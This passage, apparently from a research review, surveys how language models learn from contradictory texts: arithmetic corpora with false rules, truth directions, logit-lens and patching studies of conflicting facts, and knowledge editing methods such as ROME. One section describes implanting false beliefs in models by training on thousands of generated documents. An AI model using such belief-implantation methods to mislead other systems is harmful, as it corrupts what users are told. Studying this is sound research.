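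Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that the program could have written for a problem:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)).

In the example the share is exactly 50 percent, as it is for a model that has memorised both solutions to every problem. Any model that only reproduces frequencies gets this score, so a higher one indicates a preference for the correct answer.

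| Weights in the model | Share against random errors | Pair accuracy against random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, only the largest of these models favoured the correct solution. Its pair accuracy was 37 points above chance, compared with 9 points for the share.

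Smaller models give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. On a related corpus with no errors, the share was 99.7 percent for the largest model but only 64.1 percent for the smallest. The probability given to these wrong answers could also hide a weak preference for the truth. In a second corpus, where each problem had either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference was already present at 12 million weights and reached 59.4 percent at 86 million.

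Models of every size showed no preference between the correct rule and a single false rule. Their scores were slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7 and 49.3 percent. Krestnikov also found no preference with Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" had become "Japan" and every "Paris" had become "Tokyo". When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the smallest model followed it. It preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when false solutions made up 60 percent of the corpus, and in 90 percent when they made up 80 percent. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution.

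Random errors were much less effective, even when they outnumbered correct solutions four to one. At that ratio, the correct solution still had a 36 percent share in the largest model, compared with the 20 percent expected if the model had simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data.

The type of error also affected the answers the models wrote. At 86 million weights, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of test problems, compared with 35.5 percent for models trained with a false rule. Random errors divide probability among many wrong answers, which distorts pair accuracy but does help a model write correct answers. A model that always continues with the most probable text can reach the correct answer even if that answer has less than half the probability, as long as the errors split the rest. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows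 that a model can outperform every writer it learned from in the same way, provided that the writers make different mistakes.

### The compression explanation

Compression is a possible explanation, and the title of Krestnikov's paper refers to it. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text. A correct method takes little space to store because one description covers every problem, while random errors have to be stored one by one. A single false rule takes about as little space as the correct one, so the model should not favor either. If this explanation is right, the model should assign less probability to a false system the longer its description is. Krestnikov tested this prediction twice.

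The first test used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the smallest model's pair accuracy from 47 to 79 percent, and an earlier version of the paper presented this jump as its main evidence for compression. But the share stayed at 48 percent, so the model had only divided the same probability between two wrong answers. With ten rules, pair accuracy reached 90 percent while the share fell to 39 percent.

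In the second test, Krestnikov used one false rule and lengthened its fixed table of errors from 1 entry to 64. The rule adds an error from the table to the correct product of two numbers. The remainder after dividing the first number by the table's length determines which error to add. If the errors for remainders 0 to 3 are 3, 7, −2 and 5, then 6 × 7 becomes 40, because 6 divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 2. In the largest model, as the table grew, the correct answer's share against the one false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent, as the compression explanation predicts. Its share against all the answers the table could produce fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent, because the model had not fully learned the long table and spread its probability over several entries.

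Krestnikov now reports both tests as negative controls, which show how large an effect can appear when the preference has not grown. The revised paper withdraws the claim that the preference depends on how long the false system's description is. It keeps compression as a motivation rather than a measured mechanism.

The second test also produced an exception to the main result. A table with one entry is a single consistent false rule, yet the correct answer had a share above 50 percent at every model size. The rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the other steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

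### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment kept the list of possible wrong answers the same, at about 17 per problem, and changed only how the corpus chose among them. In one version the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem picked the error from a table of ten, so a model could learn which error to expect. Krestnikov trained models of up to 3.08 billion weights and tested them on new problems. The correct answer's share was:

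| Errors in the corpus | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Picked by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share rose to between 48 and 49 percent. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, in a way that no model learned, the share was about the same as with random errors. The share therefore seems to depend on whether a model can predict the error.

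At 474 million weights, the models still gave the correct answer more probability than the predictable error, about 65 percent of the total for the two. On a typical problem, a 43 percent share for the correct answer would therefore leave about a quarter for the predictable error and about a third for all the other wrong answers together. The models may have been less sure of the arithmetic. The two versions of the corpus also contained different problems, so the comparison is less exact.

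### A correct rule behind wrong answers

A network can also learn a correct rule that its answers don't show. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In the hardest version, 80 percent of the training answers were randomly chosen wrong ones. The networks memorised many of these and did badly on sums they hadn't seen.

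But the weights of each hidden unit contained a regular wave, and such waves can be combined to compute the correct sum. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit. The reduced network was almost perfect on new sums, while the discarded part still fitted the wrong answers. The network could learn the correct rule because each particular wrong answer was rare. If 80 percent of the answers are wrong and spread evenly over 112 possibilities, each wrong answer appears about 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the right one.

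This is encouraging for self-revision because the network already contained a rule worth keeping, even though it conflicted with the memorised answers. But Liu and Lu found the rule by using the known mathematical solution to modular addition. A more general method, which separated whole units that carry the rule from those that store memorised answers, improved accuracy less because most units do some of both.

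### Which source a model follows

Krestnikov gave correct and wrong solutions the same style, but real texts contain clues to their reliability. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use these clues. They further trained an existing model, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, rather than training one from scratch. For example, a person's biographies in newspaper style gave one birth date, and those in the style of a novel gave another.

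The model then assigned a higher probability to the newspaper version in 64 percent of tests against novels and 61 percent of tests against social media. It assigned a higher probability to the correctly spelled version than to the poorly spelled one in 60 percent of tests. The newspaper version was more probable than the novel version in 80 percent of tests on birth dates, but in only 55 percent of tests on employers.

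Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour the kinds of text that agree with most other texts. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added further biographies that mostly supported the first group. The model then favoured the first group even on people for whom there was no supporting text. When both groups had equal support, it favoured neither. Equal support also removed the preference for newspapers over novels, and a nine-to-one ratio of supporting texts in favour of the novels reversed it.

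So a model can use agreement among its training texts to learn which side of a new contradiction to take. This involves more than counting the texts on each side of the disputed fact, but it still favours the majority. Sources that all repeat one falsehood would gain influence in the same way as accurate sources that agree.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a similar pattern when two passages in a prompt conflict. Most of their 13 models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

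### How representations of truth arise

Probes can often separate true from false statements along a single direction in a model's activations. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this direction arises because falsehoods tend to occur together. If one sentence in a text is false, the next is more likely to be false as well, so a model that keeps track of truth can predict the text better. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, it was about twice as common as chance would predict for two events from the same article to both be marked as certainly not having happened. This evidence is indirect because the marks record whether the events happened, not whether the article is reliable.

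One experiment tested the idea on artificial texts with two subjects and two attributes, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In 99 percent of the texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A small network memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps. Its internal representations began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the memorised second attribute when the first one was wrong.

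The network does this by comparing what it reads with what it has memorised. It adds numbers for the subject and the attribute, which largely cancel out if the two match and leave a large remainder if they don't. The network then rescales the total, which also includes its prediction of the next attribute, to a fixed size. The prediction comes out strong after a match because there is little else in the total, and weak after a mismatch because the remainder makes up most of it.

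Networks trained the same way on only true texts did not develop the separation. Contradictory data were therefore a source of learning in this experiment, because the false texts made it useful to represent truth. But "truth" here means the attribute that usually appears with a subject in the texts. If most texts gave Lima as the capital of France, the same mechanism would treat "Paris" as the mismatch.

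Some of this carries over to a real model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. It gave a correct answer 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones, and shifting its activations towards "true" raised the probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues consider their mechanism one of several possible ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the truth direction varies between layers, between factual and reasoning tasks, and with the instructions in the prompt.

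More training does not steadily improve a model's ability to judge truth either. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested the OLMo 3 models at many points during pre-training. The prompts contained obvious truths and falsehoods as examples, followed by common misconceptions and surprising truths to judge, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. The models repeatedly switched between tracking what is true and what sounds true. A single training step hardly changed the results, so these switches are not the rapid oscillations that occur at the edge of stability. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple and more general ways of solving a task compete for limited space in the network.

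### Consistent falsehoods and self-revision

The argument for self-revision assumes that a model can detect its conflicts and that what it finds shows which side to change. These experiments bear on both assumptions. When the errors in the texts are random, the model holds one strong answer and many weak ones, so strengthening the leading answer would usually move it towards the truth. If half the texts follow one false rule, the model may hold two answers of about equal strength. It could perhaps detect that conflict, but the probabilities would not show which answer to keep. If nearly all the texts repeat the same falsehood, there may be no conflict to detect.

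In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took larger models that already had other knowledge and further trained each one on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, for example that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The models mostly kept the plausible claims even when a prompt told them that their recent training had included something false. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, a model mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

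Training instilled claims less firmly when they conflicted with a lot of basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Consistent with this, Krestnikov found that the smallest model's pair accuracy rose from 47 to 71 percent when problems with a false rule also included checks against other kinds of problem. Krestnikov did not measure the share in this case, so some of the rise may come from divided probability.

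Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to detect falsehoods implanted in a smaller model. The probes detected most of them but missed three of the five plausible claims about events covered in the model's earlier training data. They may also have relied partly on how unusually often the generated documents expressed surprise. The probes were trained on researchers' labels of which claims were false, and a model revising itself would not have those labels.

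## Where a trained model holds two conflicting facts

A model's answers often don't show whether its weights hold two conflicting facts, so researchers have looked for conflicts in the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. They have mainly used the logit lens, which converts those numbers into word predictions, and activation patching, which replaces some of them to see how the answer changes.

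### The logit lens and activation patching

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the final position's list into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next word.

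The logit lens applies this final conversion after an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. For example, the lens might give Oslo 50 percent and Turin 5 percent after layer 30, but Oslo 45 percent and Turin 40 percent after layer 45. Layers 31 to 45 therefore raised Turin's probability by 35 points. Reading the stream just before and just after one component shows how much that component contributed.

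*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. The lens's results can also be hard to interpret because different layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens is meant to correct for this by training a separate conversion for each layer.

Even a good reading shows only that some information is present, not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests this in three steps:

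1. Run the model on one prompt, the source, and save the output of one component.
2. Run it on another prompt, the target, but replace that component's output with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers work as usual, and check whether the answer changes.

If copying a component's output from a prompt about someone born in Oslo changes the model's answer about Anna Berg from Turin to Oslo, that component influences which city the model names. But the copied output also carries other information about the person born in Oslo. Pham and colleagues therefore also patched between models, giving the same prompt to the conflicted model and to its clean twin, which was trained on only one biography of each person, and copying outputs from the twin into the conflicted model.

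### Two facts that both remain available

The study used four models, GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2, OPT and Qwen3, each with 1 to 4 billion weights. The universities and companies in the invented biographies had random names, such as "University of Ukopnwm", so they could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data.

For the people with two biographies, the models retained both facts after training. On average, GPT-2 XL assigned a probability of 43 percent to the answer from the first biography and 41 percent to the answer from the second. The other models were just as evenly split. The clean twins assigned the first answer a probability of 60 to 66 percent.

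Pham and colleagues also phrased each prompt in five ways. In GPT-2 XL, each of the two answers ranked first at least once for 49 percent of the people. In the other models, this happened for 65 to 69 percent. Rephrasing a question can therefore expose many conflicts, but five phrasings missed about half of them in GPT-2 XL and about a third in the other models.

Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to measure the entropy of the prediction after each layer. Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more words. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell similarly in the conflicted model and its twin until about layer 40. It then kept falling in the twin but rose in the conflicted model. The other three models showed a similar split in their late layers.

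Pham and colleagues conclude that a model settles on an answer early and that the conflicting fact affects it only in its final layers. The lens can't fully establish this, because it shows where the second answer becomes readable as a word, and the model may have retrieved that answer earlier in a form the lens misses. They acknowledge that the lens is less reliable in early layers.

### How easily the answer changes

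Patching supports the view that the last layers matter. Pham and colleagues took the cases in which a model gave the second biography's answer, and counted how often patching one layer's attention component changed it to the first biography's. Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier words. They also repeated the experiment with facts about real people and things, again planting contradictions by further training. The best layer in each model gave these results:

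| Model | Invented people, patched from another prompt | Invented people, patched from the twin | Real facts, patched from the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 24% | 21% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 | 73% | 62% | 43% |
| OPT | 65% | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 63% | 59% | 27% |

GPT-2 XL stands out because it spreads the relevant computation over more parts. It has 1,200 attention heads, the smaller units that make up attention components, while Llama 3.2 has 512. When Pham and colleagues patched the same percentage of heads in each, the two models followed much the same pattern.

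In every model, answers about real facts were harder to change. The models had probably read about many of these facts during their original training, in texts that nobody controlled. A twin in this experiment therefore lacks the contradictions the researchers planted but may hold others from its original training.

Choosing individual heads worked better than patching a whole layer. For each person, Pham and colleagues found the 30 heads that contributed most to the first biography's answer and multiplied their output by five. This changed the answer in 84 to 99 percent of cases for invented people and in 48 to 78 percent for real facts. Leaving out heads that also supported the other answer improved the results or left them unchanged.

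When two facts conflict, the one missing from the model's answer is still available, and a modest intervention can recover it. But the researchers had to give the method the answer they wanted, so it could presumably strengthen a false birthplace as well as a true one.

### The search for heads that settle conflicts

If a model had a general mechanism for resolving conflicts, the same heads should affect its answers about many different people. Pham and colleagues found between 5 and 27 heads per model that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. Patching these heads from the twin changed 5 percent of answers about invented people in GPT-2 XL and 52 percent in Qwen3, but at most 29 percent of answers about real facts in any model.

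The figure for Qwen3 is not negligible, but heads that help to recall any university or company would produce it too. Pham and colleagues think it more likely that separate circuits (groups of components that work together) retrieve the two facts, and that the more strongly activated circuit determines the answer. If so, the model never compares the facts. The researchers describe their search as coarse, and they patched only attention heads, although other parts of each layer also help to recall facts.

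Conflicts between the prompt and knowledge stored in the model's parameters look different from conflicts between two stored facts. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a replication study, confirmed that a few specialised attention heads largely determine the outcome in GPT-2 small, and found more of them in a larger model, Pythia 6.9B.

### Real facts that change or that people dispute

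The real facts came from an earlier study, *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which collected 5,689 questions about three kinds of facts. Static facts had never been edited in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Temporal facts had been edited there more than once. Disputable facts came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had reversed each other's changes, such as replacing one word with another.

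They expected models to hold more conflicting information about temporal and disputable facts, and tested three models with about 7 billion weights each. Their measure of conflict was semantic entropy. They drew ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

SE = −(1/V) Σᵥ log p(gᵥ),

where V is the number of groups and p(gᵥ) is the total probability of the answers in group *v*.

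The model then received a passage that supported a particular answer, often a false one made by swapping in a similar name. A persuasion score measured how far the passage shifted the model's distribution of answers.

Semantic entropy did not separate the kinds of fact well. Without a passage, the averages were:

| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
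| Mistral | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

Llama 2 was slightly less uncertain about changing facts than about static ones, and Qwen2 was no more uncertain about disputed facts than about static ones. These results give little support to the paper's claim that models show more internal conflict on changing and disputed facts.

The formula may be part of the reason, because it can give a higher score to a model whose answers agree than to one whose answers contradict each other. If ten answers all mean the same thing but have a total probability of only 1 percent, because the model could have worded them in many other ways, the score is 4.6 with natural logarithms. If a model gives two contradictory answers a probability of 50 percent each, the score is only 0.69.

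Missing knowledge is another likely cause. Without a passage, the models answered only 7 to 13 percent of the static and temporal questions correctly, so for most of these questions they may have had no firmly stored fact for another fact to contradict.

Semantic entropy also failed to predict whether a passage would persuade a model. For Llama 2 on temporal facts, its correlation with the persuasion score was 0.003. Passages persuaded Llama 2 less often on temporal facts (61 percent) and disputable facts (64 percent), where it might be expected to hold conflicting answers, than on static facts (78 percent). The number of edits was the best single predictor, with a correlation of −0.27, so passages shifted the answers less on facts with more edits.

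Marjanović and colleagues conclude that internal conflict makes a model harder to correct through its prompt. That may be true, but the number of edits describes Wikidata, not the model's weights. Their data also suggest a simpler reason. Without a passage in the prompt, the models gave the new answers less probability on temporal and disputable questions than on static ones, so a passage had to raise that probability further.

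### The same output from a different inside

All this work starts from contradictory texts, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a network can be divided internally even when its training data are consistent. Its fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to fracture and entangle concepts. A network fractures a concept when it uses several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one, such as separate ways of adding for calculus and for physics. It entangles concepts when changing one also changes another that should be independent.

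Fracture can produce contradictions because separate mechanisms can give incompatible answers. Correcting one mechanism may leave the others unchanged, so a network could improve its arithmetic in calculus problems but keep making the old mistakes in physics problems.

The main evidence from Kumar and colleagues is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each image by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. Kumar and colleagues took the skull's network, gave a copy of it new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

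Each unit's activity can also be drawn as an image, because the inputs are points in a plane. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. In the trained network, nothing is symmetric until the final layer, so the network seems to have learned the two halves separately. Changing a single weight in the bred network may open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes, while in the trained network it distorts the picture with no clear meaning.

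The evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 each time instead of 9. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that a later model might still be fractured inside and just have seen more examples. The skull example shows that this is possible. But if a fractured model can give correct answers, those answers can't count against the hypothesis, and only studies of a model's internals can test it.

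### Objections and follow-up experiments

One objection is that Kumar and colleagues looked at single units, while a network may store a feature as a pattern across many units, so an orderly structure could look disordered. They reply that the disorder remained when they combined units in other ways and changed many weights at once.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, show that the objection matters for another network, though they did not test the skull network. They studied a network trained on several simple cognitive tasks and tried to disable one task without harming another. Switching off chosen units failed completely, scoring 0.00 on their index of separation. Switching off chosen combinations of units raised the score to as much as 0.47.

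More direct counter-evidence comes from Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained small transformers on sequences that combined five hidden, independent processes. Tracking all combinations of the processes together takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activity, close to the 10 needed for separate tracking. Early in training, the networks tended to track the processes separately even when this made their predictions worse. This is evidence against entanglement, at least for data built from separate parts. It is weaker evidence about fracture, because the experiment did not test whether a network stores one concept several times.

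Training on the Picbreeder images can produce better-organised networks than Kumar and colleagues found, but not reliably. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) obtained partly organised networks by gradient descent when they removed units that duplicated others and retrained the rest. This worked best at a particular number of layers, which differed from image to image. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not work at all.

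Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested whether a network behaves better when its internal activity is more orderly. They trained a second network to compress the main network's activity, and rewarded the main network for being easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly became visibly more regular. On division modulo 97, an ordinary transformer learned its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the extra reward, a transformer typically solved new examples in about a twelfth of the steps.

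Both transformers ended up solving at least 99 percent of the new problems, so the extra reward made learning faster but not more accurate. The training examples were all correct and followed a single rule. Krestnikov's models learned a single false rule about as readily as the true one, so a reward for regularity might speed up the learning of a consistent falsehood just as much.

### Detecting a conflict without repairing it

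A split of 43 to 41 percent is visible in a model's final probabilities, without the logit lens. It is harder to tell conflict from ignorance without a clean twin model for comparison, and semantic entropy failed to do so for real facts. Classifiers that recognise when a fact clashes with a model's knowledge don't need a twin, and neither do probes that look for truth without labels.

A readable signal may also have little influence on the answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) selected the attention heads that best revealed which of a fixed set of answers a model preferred. Intervening on these heads did not consistently have more effect than intervening on randomly chosen ones. Heads that let a detector report a conflict accurately might therefore still be a poor place to intervene.

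No study described here found a component that repairs a conflict. Kumar and colleagues compare human revision to realising that two overlapping maps show the same place, and say that such deliberate reorganisation "has no clear analog in LLMs today". The model that Fan and colleagues later gave tools to edit its own weights comes closer, but it had graded answers to guide it. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, even a successful intervention changed only one answer. It left the weights unchanged, so the two biographies would conflict again the next time someone asked about that person.

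## What happens when an edit contradicts what a model already knows

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights, so the new answer persists across conversations. An edit that contradicts a fact the model has already learned is called a dissonant update. Such edits are a useful test of self-revision because the experimenter chooses the new fact and can then check whether the model's other answers change to agree with it.

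### How ROME changes one fact

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), one of the best-known editing methods. It treats a weight matrix *W* in a transformer layer as a store of keys and values, like the small matrix that held the birthplaces of Anna Berg and Anna Borg. At the last word of a subject's name, *W* receives a pattern *k* and outputs a pattern *Wk*, which carries information about the subject to later layers.

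Suppose someone wants to change Anna Berg's birthplace from Oslo to Lima. ROME does this in four steps:

1. Choose a layer. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name, which spoiled the answer, and then restored the clean values at one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back.
2. Run the model on several texts that end in "Anna Berg" and average the patterns that enter *W*. This gives the key *k*ₑ.
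3. Search for a value *v*ₑ that makes the model continue "Anna Berg was born in" with "Lima".
4. Change *W* so that *k*ₑ produces *v*ₑ.

The new matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*ₑ), with *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*ₑ,

where *C* is the average of *kk*ᵀ over many keys from ordinary text. If *k*ₑ enters the new matrix, the two factors *u*ᵀ*k*ₑ cancel and the output is exactly *v*ₑ. The added term is one column multiplied by one row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

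The matrix *C* limits the damage to other facts. Without it, *u* would equal *k*ₑ, and every other key's output would shift in proportion to its overlap with *k*ₑ. If the keys have length 1 and Anna Borg's overlaps with Anna Berg's by 0.6, Anna Borg's output would shift by 60 percent of the change from Oslo to Lima. *C* turns *u* away from directions that other keys often use. In a layer with two inputs that stored only these two keys, *u* would be at right angles to Anna Borg's key, and her output would not change. A real layer stores far more keys than it has inputs, so some interference remains.

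### The consequences an edit leaves behind

The formula guarantees a new output for one key, but it includes no step for finding other statements that depended on the old fact. A model that gave Anna Berg's birthplace as Oslo may also name her when someone asks for famous people born there. That answer may depend mainly on the key for "Oslo", whose output the edit barely changes. The edited model can then give her birthplace as Lima and still list her among people born in Oslo, although its answers were consistent before the edit.

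Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a test of these effects with 5,000 edits. Editing methods often failed it, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. *The Future of Facts* (2026) still lists missed ripple effects among the known failures of knowledge editing, along with side effects on nearby facts.

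It can be hard to say what else should change after an edit. If Anna Berg was born in Lima, she may be Peruvian, or her parents may have been Norwegians working abroad. Hase and colleagues treat editing as belief revision, where the right consequences depend on background beliefs that the edit request leaves out. In their artificial world they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from each edit, and the edited model fell short of that standard. Slocum and colleagues met the same difficulty with the false cube law of gravity, since the year might have a different length under that law, or some further mechanism might preserve it. They therefore wrote several paragraphs about the imagined world before generating any training text.

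Two edits can also contradict each other. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) tests this with a set of problems called ConflictEdit. Suppose one edit makes Ivo the husband of Anna Berg, and a later one makes Clara the wife of Ivo. ROME would store the first under "Anna Berg" and the second under "Ivo", so the second would not overwrite the first. Other edits conflict only when combined with a further fact or rule. Editing methods had trouble with both kinds of conflict.

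The same paper's RoundEdit test changes a fact and then changes it back. An editor might replace Tom Hanks's profession, "actor", with a false one and then restore it. Ideally the two edits would cancel out, but most methods leave other correct answers, such as "producer", less probable than before. The paper calls this knowledge distortion. A test that checked only one profession would miss it, because the model would answer "actor" again.

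According to *OneEdit* (2024), repeatedly editing one fact leaves traces of earlier versions in the weights, and these conflict with each other. OneEdit keeps a database of facts outside the model and checks each new edit against it. It also saves the weight change from each edit so that users can undo it later. This makes conflicts between edits easy to find, but the database detects them, not the model, and it contains only the facts that someone has entered.

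Further training can also leave traces of the old fact. *The Future of Facts* compares the answers a model writes with its judgements of whether a given answer is correct. After training on an updated fact, a model could write the new answer but accept both the old and the new one as correct when asked to check them. The paper calls this state a "multi-verse". It is an intra-memory conflict that does not show in the answers the model writes.

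Newer editors mainly try to protect unrelated facts. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, constrains its change to the matrix, Δ, so that Δ*k* is close to zero for keys from ordinary text. The layer then returns almost the same values for those keys as before. But this also protects statements that the edit has made false, so it does not help with ripple effects.

Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on 24 false claims, splitting several paragraphs of supporting detail for each claim into single-sentence edits. The edited models often learned one aspect of a claim but failed to use it in related tasks. Adding more rewordings of each edit did not consistently help. The researchers trace part of the problem to the key, the pattern that AlphaEdit reads at the end of the subject. That pattern also reflects everything earlier in the sentence, so an edit made from a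 long sentence can become tied to that sentence's wording. These detailed claims are a harder test than the short facts that such methods usually target.

### One thousand contradictions

The tests above cover facts connected with the edit, but Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) tested unrelated facts. They trained GPT-2 small on 2,000 short facts, then on 1,000 further facts that contradicted nothing, and finally on 1,000 statements that contradicted the second set. They then measured how many of the original 2,000 facts the model still got right.

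After the compatible facts, the model still got about 93 percent of the original facts right. After the contradictions, it got 18 percent right, although none of the contradictions concerned those facts.

Clemente and colleagues also tested whether they could protect old facts by choosing where to store new ones. During the earlier training they had added up the size of each neuron's gradients. They called neurons with high totals stubborn and those with low totals plastic, and then let the new training change only a chosen group. With compatible facts this worked, since changing only plastic neurons kept more than 98 percent of the old facts. With contradictions it did not. The table gives the share of old facts that survived, followed by the share of contradicting facts that the model learned:

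| Method | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 11% / 100% | 24% / 100% | 18% / 99% |
| Training the 8,000 neurons with the largest gradients on the new facts | 60% / 99% | 54% / 97% | 20% / 100% |
| Training 8,000 plastic neurons | 91% / 2% | 43% / 6% | 22% / 28% |
| ROME | 89% / 24% | 43% / 30% | 15% / 16% |
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME for many edits at once | 96% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 61% / 20% |

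The methods that best protected the old facts learned almost none of the new ones. Even when the plastic neurons learned only 28 percent of 1,000 contradictions, the model lost more than three quarters of the old facts. A later version of the paper reports losses of up to 80 percent of unrelated facts after as few as 10 to 100 contradictions.

The same pattern appeared in the larger GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion weights. GPT-2 XL lost many old facts even when it failed to learn the contradictions.

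Because contradictions did so much harm, Clemente and colleagues wanted to detect them before training on them. They gave a model familiar, contradicting and novel facts, and computed the activations and gradients for each fact without changing any weights. They then trained standard classifiers to sort the facts into the three groups using simple statistics from each layer, such as the mean and the largest value. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The best classifier was right 99.5 percent of the time on a model they had just trained on the familiar facts. On an ordinary pre-trained GPT-2, using facts it already knew as the familiar ones, a classifier was right about 95 percent of the time. A classifier that used only the model's output probabilities reached 98 percent in both cases.

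These scores may overstate how well the method works because the novel facts are easy to spot. Clemente and colleagues had another language model invent them, and it produced statements such as "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". The researchers plan harder tests. The classifiers also compare an incoming statement with what the model has learned, which is easier than finding two conflicting facts that are both already in the weights. A developer could use the classifiers to detect a dissonant update, but not to determine whether the old fact or the new one is true.

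### Whether the contradiction causes the damage

Clemente and colleagues suggest that neural networks may have a fundamental problem with contradictions, but their contradictory training also differed from the compatible training in other ways.

The models had gone through an extra round of training, because they had to learn 1,000 facts before they could learn statements that contradicted them. That extra round probably explains little of the drop in performance after the contradictions. Performance fell by only about 7 percentage points after the round with compatible facts, and by about ten times as much after the contradictions.

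The length of training matters more. When Clemente and colleagues trained all the weights, the models needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictions as to learn compatible facts. Suppose a model gives the old answer a probability of 99.9 percent and the new one 0.01 percent. The scores behind those probabilities differ by ln(0.999/0.0001), or about 9.2, and training has to close that gap before the new answer can become the more likely one. With an unfamiliar subject, all the answers may start with nearly equal scores. Some of the damage could therefore come from the larger weight changes needed to overturn a confident prediction. If so, contradicting weakly held facts should do less harm.

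But longer training can't be the whole explanation. Clemente and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they kept the settings the same for both kinds of fact. The models learned the contradictions poorly but still lost many of their old facts.

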